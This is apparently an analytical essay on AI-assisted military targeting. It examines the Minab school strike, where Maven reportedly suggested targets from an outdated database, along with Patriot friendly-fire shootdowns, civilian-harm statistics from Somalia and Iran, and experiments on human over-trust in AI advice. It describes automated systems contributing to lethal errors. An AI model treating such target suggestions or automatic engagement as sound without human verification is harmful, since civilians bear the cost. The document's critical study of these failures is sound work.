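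The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. A general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted a first version of the report in April. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to a Crust News summary of Bloomberg reporting. There was no sign of its release by early December. The publicly known findings come from officials who spoke anonymously, so some details may change when the Pentagon publishes the report.

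### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on the same block as Revolutionary Guard navy buildings and had once been part of their base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the two between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls became visible. NBC News dates the separation earlier, to roughly 15 years ago, as Gizmodo notes. It is unclear when the school opened, but its murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years.

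In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times reported this, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

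The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, plans to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but the transition is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, US target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

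Few people were available to correct such entries. Iran's navy was not a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

Old imagery alone does not explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence had stood for at least three years, and an analyst noticed the changes that year. If the figure is right, staff had a picture that showed signs of a school and a database entry that described a naval building. Someone who opens the picture only to confirm the entry may stop looking after seeing walls and a large roof.

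Former officials interviewed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the compound would have been a deliberate target, taken from a list that US staff had compiled over decades. The DIA passed the school building to Central Command labelled as military, and officers there produced the coordinates for the strike.

Several checks could still have caught the error. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Reviewers would also have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had looked odd, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare new and old images in detail. Commanders could also have requested vetting by the intelligence agencies, which US doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence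 official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone requested the vetting or the image comparison.

The platform used to develop targets also showed staff repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes.

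Maven's role is the least certain part of the sequence. US forces used the system in the campaign, and The Decoder reports that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number Central Command announced as struck, so the Minab compound may well have been among the suggestions. The software could have suggested it without assessing the building, since a program that ranks entries in a target database will put forward a school if the DIA has coded it as a naval facility.

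### Old data, trust in software and pressure for speed

Officials and other insiders have given three explanations for the strike: old data, too much trust in AI, and commanders in a hurry. These problems have different remedies, so it matters whether the strike would have happened without each one.

The earliest explanation was old data. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that the error probably reflected a common human mistake in wartime. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. If the data had been correct, the strike on the school would almost certainly not have happened, because staff would have removed the school from the list. The missiles aimed at the base next door would still have arrived, and their blast or debris might have hurt some of the children.

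However, the wrong entry had existed for about a decade without causing harm. Any large target database will contain outdated entries, so officers are supposed to check them before a strike. Old data explains how the school got onto the list but doesn't explain why nobody removed it.

The same thing has happened without AI. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people, after the CIA wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

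By September 2026 the explanation had widened to include AI. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), Bloomberg's sources said that Pentagon investigators had identified a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, as well as outdated intelligence. Crust News uses the stronger word "overreliance" in its summary of Bloomberg's October report. On this point, these accounts deserve more weight than those from March, when the inquiry had barely started.

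Overreliance could describe several different mistakes, though. Officers might have assumed that any target displayed in Maven had already been checked, accepted the software's ranking without opening the file, or expected an alert if the site had changed. In each case, someone who looked at a recent image could have seen the playground. But in 1999, planners working from paper folders also assumed that the CIA had already checked a target. The Minab strike could therefore have happened without any trust in AI, although a screen that combines many sources may make people more likely to assume that a target has been checked.

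AI could also have contributed to the strike by lengthening the target list. If planners had been able to prepare only 100 targets for the first day, they might have left out the Minab compound or examined it more closely. This is hard to test, because the Guard's navy was a top target of the campaign and the base might have been on even a short list.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The argument holds only if the software can access such information and is instructed to look for it. By Albergotti's account, reviewers would normally have requested the image comparison only after noticing an anomaly, such as a playground, and by then they would have had little need for the software.

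Some targeting experts would instead like software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps. The added work looks small. If the comparison flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to examine, three analysts could finish in little more than a working day. Officers would also find it harder to dismiss an alert that the map shows a school at the target than a general warning about old data.

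The third explanation is speed. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. In this account, the software was right and the commanders overrode it, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. If the commanders had acted on the warnings, analysts would have looked for newer information and would probably have found the school.

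The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Commanders could still have held off on striking the targets that nobody had re-verified. Delay is less of a problem when the target is a building than when it is a mobile launcher, although sailors and equipment at the base might have left once the war started.

The number of other targets that carried the same warning also matters. If, hypothetically, 600 of 1,000 files did, an officer who dismissed the warning would have been ignoring a message that did little to single out the school. Re-checking all 600 at half an hour each would take 300 hours, or one ten-hour day for 30 analysts. According to The New York Times, the DIA and NGA have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional and functional commands. On these invented numbers, a check would have been feasible if commanders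 had wanted one.

The timing of the attack also mattered, because the same missiles fired at night would have destroyed an empty school. But staff who believed the building belonged to the navy had no reason to avoid school hours.

If CNN's sources are right, the old entry and the decision to bypass the warnings therefore both seem to have been necessary for the strike to happen. Trust in AI may also have been necessary, depending on which check the officers skipped because of it. The people offering these explanations may have reasons to favour them. Central Command looks better if the DIA's database was at fault, and the DIA looks better if commanders ignored its warnings. Emphasising AI could draw attention away from both organisations.

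### A data failure and perhaps a specification failure

The Minab strike was a data failure because the entry for the building was wrong. Whether it was also a specification failure depends on what commanders were trying to achieve when they bypassed the warnings.

The formal objective included accuracy. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the precautions that US forces had adopted in recent years included using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target is lawful. If commanders broke these rules, the objective was sound and they failed to follow it. But if their working objective was to have enough targets ready for the first day, they met it, and that objective did not require the files to be current. That would be a specification failure at the level of the organisation.

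CNN's account of a rush to provide targets supports the second reading, though the evidence is weaker than in Gaza. Israeli officers described being judged by the number of targets they generated, but nobody has reported that Central Command's staff had a quota. Optional vetting is a clearer gap in the specification, because an officer could follow the doctrine exactly without asking the agencies whether the file was up to date. An official told Bowman and Brumfiel (2026) that Central Command had only one staff member assigned to limiting civilian casualties by the time of the strike.

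The missiles apparently hit the building at which Central Command had aimed them, and the building would have counted towards the first day's total of targets struck. The strike would therefore have counted as a success by the usual military measures of accuracy and target count, neither of which would have shown that the building was a school.

In September, according to Crust News, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in the Minab school strike. The mission concluded that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that leaving the database out of date was worse than "mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

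### The damage assessment that stopped after two stages

US battle damage assessment has three stages. Within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts (usually from the DIA) review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources said commanders almost always order this stage after a noteworthy strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered it for Minab.

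A US official told CNN that the Pentagon's investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the incident called for an independent inquiry and the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources disagreed, saying they could have. The official's concern about independence is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the faulty data and would have been reviewing its own work, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the findings from people who were still choosing targets.

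The same source suggested another motive, saying that senior leaders did not want to repeat an episode from a year earlier, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's statement that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House was angry, and the agency's director later lost his job. The source is anonymous and was interpreting other people's motives, but the episode does give officials a reason to be wary of a full assessment.

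Whatever the motive for the delay, it may have left staff elsewhere in the targeting system working unaware of the error. Investigators interviewed the service members involved, but Central Command restricted what they had learned to a handful of officers while it was still striking Iran. One of CNN's sources said that officials understood the error within days.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

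During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but no one was hurt. In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's conclusions on the first shootdown, and in 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its wider review.

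A Patriot battery fired on the first aircraft, a British Tornado, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classifies objects partly by how they fly. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the battery's crew believed it was heading towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The British board found that the Tornado's flight had met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

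Other protections were missing. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's coded signal, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units shared. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

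On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track appeared, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

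The Tornado case is a clearer specification failure than Minab. The software correctly applied criteria that were wrong for Iraq. A designer has good reason to write a broad rule, since missing a real missile could kill the whole crew. The risk of a broad rule depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The same arithmetic applied to SKYNET's search for couriers.

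The Defense Science Board also criticised the way the Army used the system. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

Trust explains less about the Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado than this criticism might suggest. The crew had no transponder reply, no shared air picture and only a minute to act. Little on their screens contradicted the classification, so the decision barely fits the definition of automation bias. More sceptical operators might have waited, but they would have risked their own lives on a doubt they could not check. Tighter criteria and a working data link would have protected the Tornado without requiring the crew to take that risk.

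Under the practice Albergotti describes, reviewers at Central Command, by contrast, had at least a day, and the missing information had existed for years. People already controlled the decision, but they needed the analyst's note or a reason to look for it. Giving a person more control, as the Defense Science Board proposed for Patriot, would therefore not have saved the school.

### How the Navy handled similar automation

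The US Navy's AEGIS system also tracks aircraft and missiles and can engage them automatically. Scharre contrasts the Navy's use of AEGIS with the Army's use of Patriot. A ship's captain and officers write rules, called doctrine statements, that specify which kinds of track the system may engage on its own and which require a person's approval. They fit the rules to the expected threat and the surrounding traffic, and test them before relying on them. Crew members can also use a physical switch to block the system from firing.

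The practice addresses the fault the British board found. An Army officer with the same duty would have had to work out, before the invasion, which anti-radiation missiles Iraq might fire and how those missiles fly. The officer might still have set the criteria too broadly, but would have known what they were. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators need this kind of expertise to supervise automation, and that routine drills do not provide it.

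AEGIS ships did not face the same mixture of ballistic missiles and low-flying friendly aircraft in 2003, so the absence of similar accidents at sea is weak evidence that their practice was safer. The crew of an AEGIS ship, the USS *Vincennes*, also made a far deadlier mistake in July 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Carefully written rules can limit software errors, but they did not stop a frightened crew from misreading correct data.

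### What one inquiry can establish about cause

The British board had the classification criteria and evidence of how the Tornado was flying, so it could explain the loss in detail and judge what would probably have happened if the Patriot crew had waited to fire. To explain the Minab strike in similar detail, investigators would need the history of the building's database entry, a log of who dismissed the warnings, and a record of what Maven displayed and how long officers looked at it. If the Pentagon's report contains these, it could settle whether officers relied on the software or worked around its warnings.

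Even with a complete record, investigators could not assign each failure a share of the blame, because narrower criteria, a working transponder, a data link or a short delay might each have been enough to save the Tornado. It is more useful to ask how many other errors each remedy would prevent. Correcting the Minab entry protects one building, while connecting the analyst's tool to the target database could protect every site that someone has left a note about.

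An inquiry into one disaster cannot establish how common the error was. Investigators looked at Minab because children died there, and probably nobody would have investigated if the same database had led to a strike on an empty warehouse. Commanders may have bypassed the same warnings for hundreds of other targets whose entries turned out to be correct. If 600 files carried a warning and only the school's was wrong, the error rate among them was about 0.2 percent. If another 30 were wrong, it was about 5 percent. The inquiry would look much the same in both cases, although in the second US forces would have hit many more wrong buildings.

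Incident investigations would also leave out the errors that software prevented. If an officer had used Maven to find a recent image and removed a clinic from the target list, there would have been no incident to investigate. The Minab strike therefore cannot show whether AI made the campaign as a whole more or less dangerous for civilians.

The Pentagon could estimate the error rate by taking a random sample of the targets struck on the first day and having analysts compare each database entry with the latest imagery from before the strike, without knowing which entries had carried warnings. If errors were much more common among entries with warnings, commanders could estimate how many they had missed by bypassing those warnings. If errors were equally common in both groups, the warnings did not help identify them, and the military would need another way to decide which files to re-check.

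## Strike records on civilian harm before and after AI entered US targeting

Supporters of military AI say it makes strikes more accurate and spares civilians, a claim that no single incident can test. In November 2026 a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of their joint investigation. *Pentagon AI speeds warfare in Iran strikes, raising questions of accountability* (2026) reports the Pentagon's argument that centralising targeting improves accuracy and reduces civilian casualties. The Israeli military makes a similar argument for its own tools.

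Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, also argues that the technology deters adversaries, who can see that they have nothing like it (24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO*, 2026). This claim cannot be tested with strike records, because they cover only the wars that happened. Jan Egeland, who heads the Norwegian Refugee Council, warns in his foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) that AI can generate potential targets faster than people can accurately validate them.

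Both sides could be partly right. If AI makes each strike safer but lets a force strike far more often, more civilians may die in total.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

The most direct test so far comes from Somalia, where Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes since 2007. According to Katrina Manson's book, Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The table gives Bot Mutiny's reported figures and the deaths per strike and ratios calculated from them.

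| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. To keep total deaths at 25 while striking 2.4 times as often, US forces would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58 percent.

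The share of strikes in which Airwars found civilian harm rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise could be chance. The standard test divides the gap between the two shares, about 6 percentage points, by the typical gap that chance alone would produce, also about 6 points. The result, called z, is about 1.1, and researchers usually want at least 1.96 before they rule out chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap this large would still appear more than a quarter of the time. For the rise to pass the test, Airwars would have had to find harm in about 41 of the later strikes, or more than one in four.

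The same figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. Shabibi is therefore right that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia, but the figures also don't show that it made each strike more dangerous. A researcher would need nearly 700 strikes in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from one in seven to one in five.

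Deaths per strike is an even less reliable measure, because a few very deadly strikes can dominate the total. A single strike that killed 19 people could account for the whole increase. The number of strikes, however, grew far too much for the change to be chance.

The counts are also uncertain. *Back Again* (2023), a UCLA law paper, found that US Africa Command had claimed 245 of the 329 likely US airstrikes in the Airwars data. The rest may include covert US strikes and strikes by another country's aircraft, a problem that Hiiraan Online discusses. The gap is much wider for deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since the campaign began in 2007 for which it rates the evidence as fair or better. The US military had confirmed five, so a researcher who relied on the official count would have almost nothing to compare.

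### What else changed in 2017

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era limits (The Intercept, 2019). Those limits had required US forces to have near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The Trump administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

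Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. In 2019 Amnesty International concluded that the looser rules had led to mistakes and fatal misidentifications, but Africa Command rejected all its findings (The Intercept, *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks*, 2019). A drone pilot and strike analyst who served there in 2018 said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes" (Mail & Guardian). The Pentagon's investigation of a strike that year acknowledged that it had killed a woman and a child but found that the personnel had followed standard procedures (The Intercept, 2023). If that finding is correct, the procedures were inadequate, and better detection software would not have changed them.

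Maven may also have contributed to the rise in strikes, since CSIS lists slow strikes among the problems it was meant to solve. But special operators in Somalia disconnected the early software, so for part of the "after" period Maven may have been present in the country without influencing many strikes. If so, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the new rules and provides little evidence about the software's effect, good or bad.

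Monthly figures would help to separate the effect of the looser rules from that of Maven, because the last nine months of the "before" period already fell under those rules. If strikes and civilian harm jumped in the spring of 2017 and then levelled off, the rules would be the more likely cause. A second jump in 2018 would strengthen the evidence that Maven contributed, if operators were using it by then.

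The Pentagon could settle the matter more directly by disclosing which strikes used AI, but it rarely does. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the investigation.

### The strikes at Barisha and al-Qaim

Some of the missing information has become public in two cases. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was on his way home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right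 arm.

Shabibi's account of Maven's role in the raid comes from Manson's book. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

Maven succeeded by the measure used for detectors, because it correctly detected a vehicle. But the commander needed to know who was inside and whether they were a threat, which a vehicle label did not show.

Barisha is stronger evidence than Minab that AI contributed to civilian deaths. Without the detection, the observers would probably have kept overlooking the vehicle, and the three men would probably have got home. But if fighters had been driving to defend al-Baghdadi that night, the same alert could have saved the raiding force. One case cannot show how often each outcome occurs.

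The second case is the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student in al-Qaim, Iraq. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Al-Rawi had stepped outside after hearing noise overhead, and a missile hit a parked car a few metres from him.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets for those strikes (Bloomberg News, *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). She stressed that the software found possible targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step. When the software made a mistake, she said, "it tends to be pretty obvious". That may be true when a rock is labelled as a launcher, but it was not true at Barisha, where the label was correct.

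The military eventually accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. When reporters asked in 2026 whether AI had played a part, Central Command first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Both statements could be true if nobody recorded the use of AI, but then the first would be weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

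Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent (2026, *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*) that the reply implies the military cannot trace the intelligence that led to a strike. Central Command also said it had found no errors in the vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. If that is correct, al-Rawi died beside a correctly chosen target, and more accurate target recognition would not have saved him. Preventing deaths like his with AI would require using it to look for bystanders.

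### The 2026 war in Iran

The Iran war involved far more US strikes than Somalia, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported nearly all 13,500 of them. Researchers therefore have no large group of strikes made without AI in the same war for comparison.

A defender of Maven could instead compare Iran with an earlier campaign, in Yemen in 2025. The United States carried out more than 1,000 strikes there in seven weeks, and Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths, or about 22 per 100 strikes (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). In Iran, the activist news agency HRANA had documented 1,701 civilian deaths by 7 April. Even if US forces had caused all of them and Israel none, that would be about 13 per 100 US strikes, which the defender could present as an improvement of more than 40 percent.

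That conclusion would be wrong, partly because Yemen does not provide a baseline without AI. Moore had already said in early 2024 that AI was helping to find rocket launchers there. The Yemen rate also depends heavily on two strikes. By the Pentagon's count, those strikes, on a port and a detention centre, killed 148 civilians, about two-thirds of the Airwars total. Deaths in Iran were clustered too. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), by Human Rights Activists in Iran, records 1,443 civilian deaths up to 23 March, 252 of them on a single day.

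The number of strikes is uncertain. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Senate there had been more than 13,500 strikes (Washington Examiner, *Iran's capabilities 'significantly degraded' but still a threat to Strait of Hormuz*). At the same hearing, Medill reports, he spoke of 13,629 munitions. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets. These totals should be further apart. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) explains that one strike often uses several munitions and one target may take several strikes. Officials may have used the three terms loosely, which would change any estimate of deaths per strike.

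Counts of the dead differ even more. HRANA classed 1,701 of 3,636 deaths as civilian, or 47 percent. Hengaw, a Norway-based group, counted 7,650 deaths but only 1,030 civilians, or 13.5 percent (NIAC, *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*). With counts this far apart, a change in civilian harm due to AI would have to be very large to be detectable.

Official investigations do little to resolve it. In May Cooper told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation, apparently the one into Minab. The Miami Herald reports that he conceded his staff had not investigated any of the incidents documented by The New York Times or human rights groups, and that Airwars had recorded at least 300. Some of those may have been Israeli strikes, but Central Command can't establish how many without investigating. Senators also complained in April that the Pentagon had weakened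 the programmes that prevent and investigate civilian harm (Senator Luján's office, 2026). Those cuts could have raised the death toll in Iran regardless of the software, as the looser rules could have in Somalia.

The journalist Azmat Khan, who investigated civilian deaths in earlier US air wars, told Responsible Statecraft (2026, *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase 'precision strikes' absurd*) that she saw the same problems in Iran "over and over", especially the misidentification of civilians. Her judgment counts against any claim that AI has largely solved the problem, though it does not provide an error rate.

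### Records that would allow a fair comparison

Somalia could now provide a better test than it did in 2017. Africa Command carried out 124 strikes there in 2025, about twice the previous annual record of 63, set in 2019 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*). It had announced another 106 by early December 2026. Researchers could compare these with the strikes of 2018 and 2019, when Maven was new, while allowing for changes in the rules. But the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

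For each strike, researchers would need the date, place, type of target, rules in force and what the software contributed. "Supported by Maven" is too broad, because it could describe a target that only the software had noticed or one that analysts had chosen years earlier and merely viewed on Maven's map. Separating these cases would create comparison groups even within the Iran war, which had enough strikes for statistical comparison.

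Such a record looks feasible. Wes Bryant, formerly the Pentagon's chief of civilian harm assessments, says the chain of command records every target location at multiple levels (Common Dreams). Airwars notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already attaches a standard disclosure to AI-generated intelligence products. If staff had copied such a disclosure into the strike file, Central Command could have answered the question about al-Rawi.

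Investigators would then need to assess harm the same way for both groups, preferably without knowing which strikes had used AI. They should include a random sample of strikes that drew no complaints, because deaths in a remote area with no phone signal may go unreported. If some units received new software months before others operating under the same rules, researchers could also compare how harm changed in each group.

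To prove their case, supporters would also need a record of strikes that officers cancelled because the software revealed civilians or a mistaken identity. Only the Pentagon could count these. It could also count the strikes on targets that people would have missed without AI, such as the vehicle at Barisha. With both numbers, researchers could estimate AI's effect on total deaths as well as on deaths per strike.

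## Experiments on whether people over-trust or distrust targeting advice

Even with complete strike records, researchers would struggle to tell why an officer approved a wrong target. The officer might have trusted the software, reached the same conclusion independently or had no time to think. In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and can change one condition at a time. Five recent studies did this with simulated military decisions, and their results are mixed.

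### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

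The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it more than people with none or a lot. To test this, they scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest scores, 25 percent at middling scores and 16 percent at the highest.

These figures describe switching, which is an error only when the advice is wrong. The advice was right about half the time, and participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, which is little better than guessing. A participant who was guessing would do no worse by following such advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of how much harm following it does.

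Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent.

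Those percentages appear to be calculated from all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. Cadets were still less than half as likely to make the error, but both groups' error rates were about twice the headline figures.

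The paper also seems to overstate how often people rejected correct advice, because its count appears to include people who kept a correct first answer that the AI had confirmed. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. Cadets received correct AI advice in roughly 258 of the 516 rounds and kept their first answer in 229 of those. If their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were in practice, about 199 of the 258 needed no correction. That leaves about 59 rounds in which the advice could have corrected a mistake, and cadets rejected it in about 30 of them.

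By the same rough calculation, wrong advice contradicted a correct answer about 199 times, and cadets followed it in 20 of those cases. They mostly trusted their own judgment, which protected most of their correct answers but also led them to miss about half of the available corrections. The researchers acknowledge that cadets may have kept their answers more out of confidence in themselves than distrust of the software.

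Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told its source was well tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was a sensible response to the wording, but the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had randomised which advice was right. Officers who rely on such cues need them to be accurate, and the confidence scores of the US Air Force's experimental target-recognition program were not.

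West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and its military uses, so training may explain why they did better. But the training was not randomly assigned. The academy selects its students, and they did much better on the practice task than the public, who scored 52 percent. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. A stronger test would be to give the training to a random half of a class and compare the two halves.

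Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The task also could not detect errors of omission.

### Simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In the experiment, 135 students saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the place as holding enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though the students did not know this. The student could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

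When the robot disagreed, students changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their answers after the robot disagreed were right only 53.8 percent of the time. In a second experiment with 423 people online, participants changed their identification in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Accuracy over all trials fell by only about half as much, because the robot agreed with participants in the other half of the trials.

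Results from a talking robot may also apply to targeting software, because the robot's human qualities made little difference. In the second experiment, participants deferred in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanlike figure and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box.

Participants deferred to the robot even though they had no quota to meet and could take as long as they liked to decide. The robot had also told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. They never learned whether their earlier choices had been right. Israeli officers described a similar lack of feedback after strikes on junior targets.

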